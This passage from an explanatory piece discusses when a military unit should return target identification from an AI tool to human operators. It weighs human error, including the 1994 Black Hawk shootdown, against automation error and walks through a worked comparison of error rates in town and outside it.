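Three hours may be acceptable for surveillance video, but a missile defence crew has to choose its mode before an attack because it can't call in more people while a missile is in the air. Trained operators should already be following the same targets and ready to take control, and the crew should practise changing modes with a screen full of targets.

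### People also make grave mistakes

One objection is that returning the task to people may lead to worse results. People are slower, they get tired, and they make mistakes too. In a 1994 case that GAO (1997) examined, two American fighter pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones, and shot them down, killing 26 people.

The objection is most persuasive when many missiles arrive at once. Hawley accepts that people could be overwhelmed in such an attack, and that operators who distrust the automation too much may interfere with a system that is working. A pause would probably have saved the Tornado, but the Patriot crew might have died if they had waited and the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

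A commander can't assume that people are safer. The choice between an earlier model and human-run methods should depend on how people perform in tests with the same targets, time limits and equipment they would have if they took the task back. Their results from before the AI was introduced are a useful baseline but may no longer be accurate.

In the example, version 3 gets 25% of its marks wrong in the town and 5% elsewhere. Suppose a drill shows that the human team now gets 15% wrong in the town and 6% elsewhere. People would still be the better choice in the town, although the unit would have to check their work and look for the cause of their errors. Outside the town, returning the task to people would produce fewer marks and make them slightly less accurate. The commander should keep the tool there unless it fails in some more dangerous way, such as by marking ambulances.

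If the drill showed that people misidentified 30% of the vehicles in the town, the unit would have no acceptable way to identify them there. The commander would have to find another sensor, ask for a better-trained team, or stop missions that depend on those identifications.
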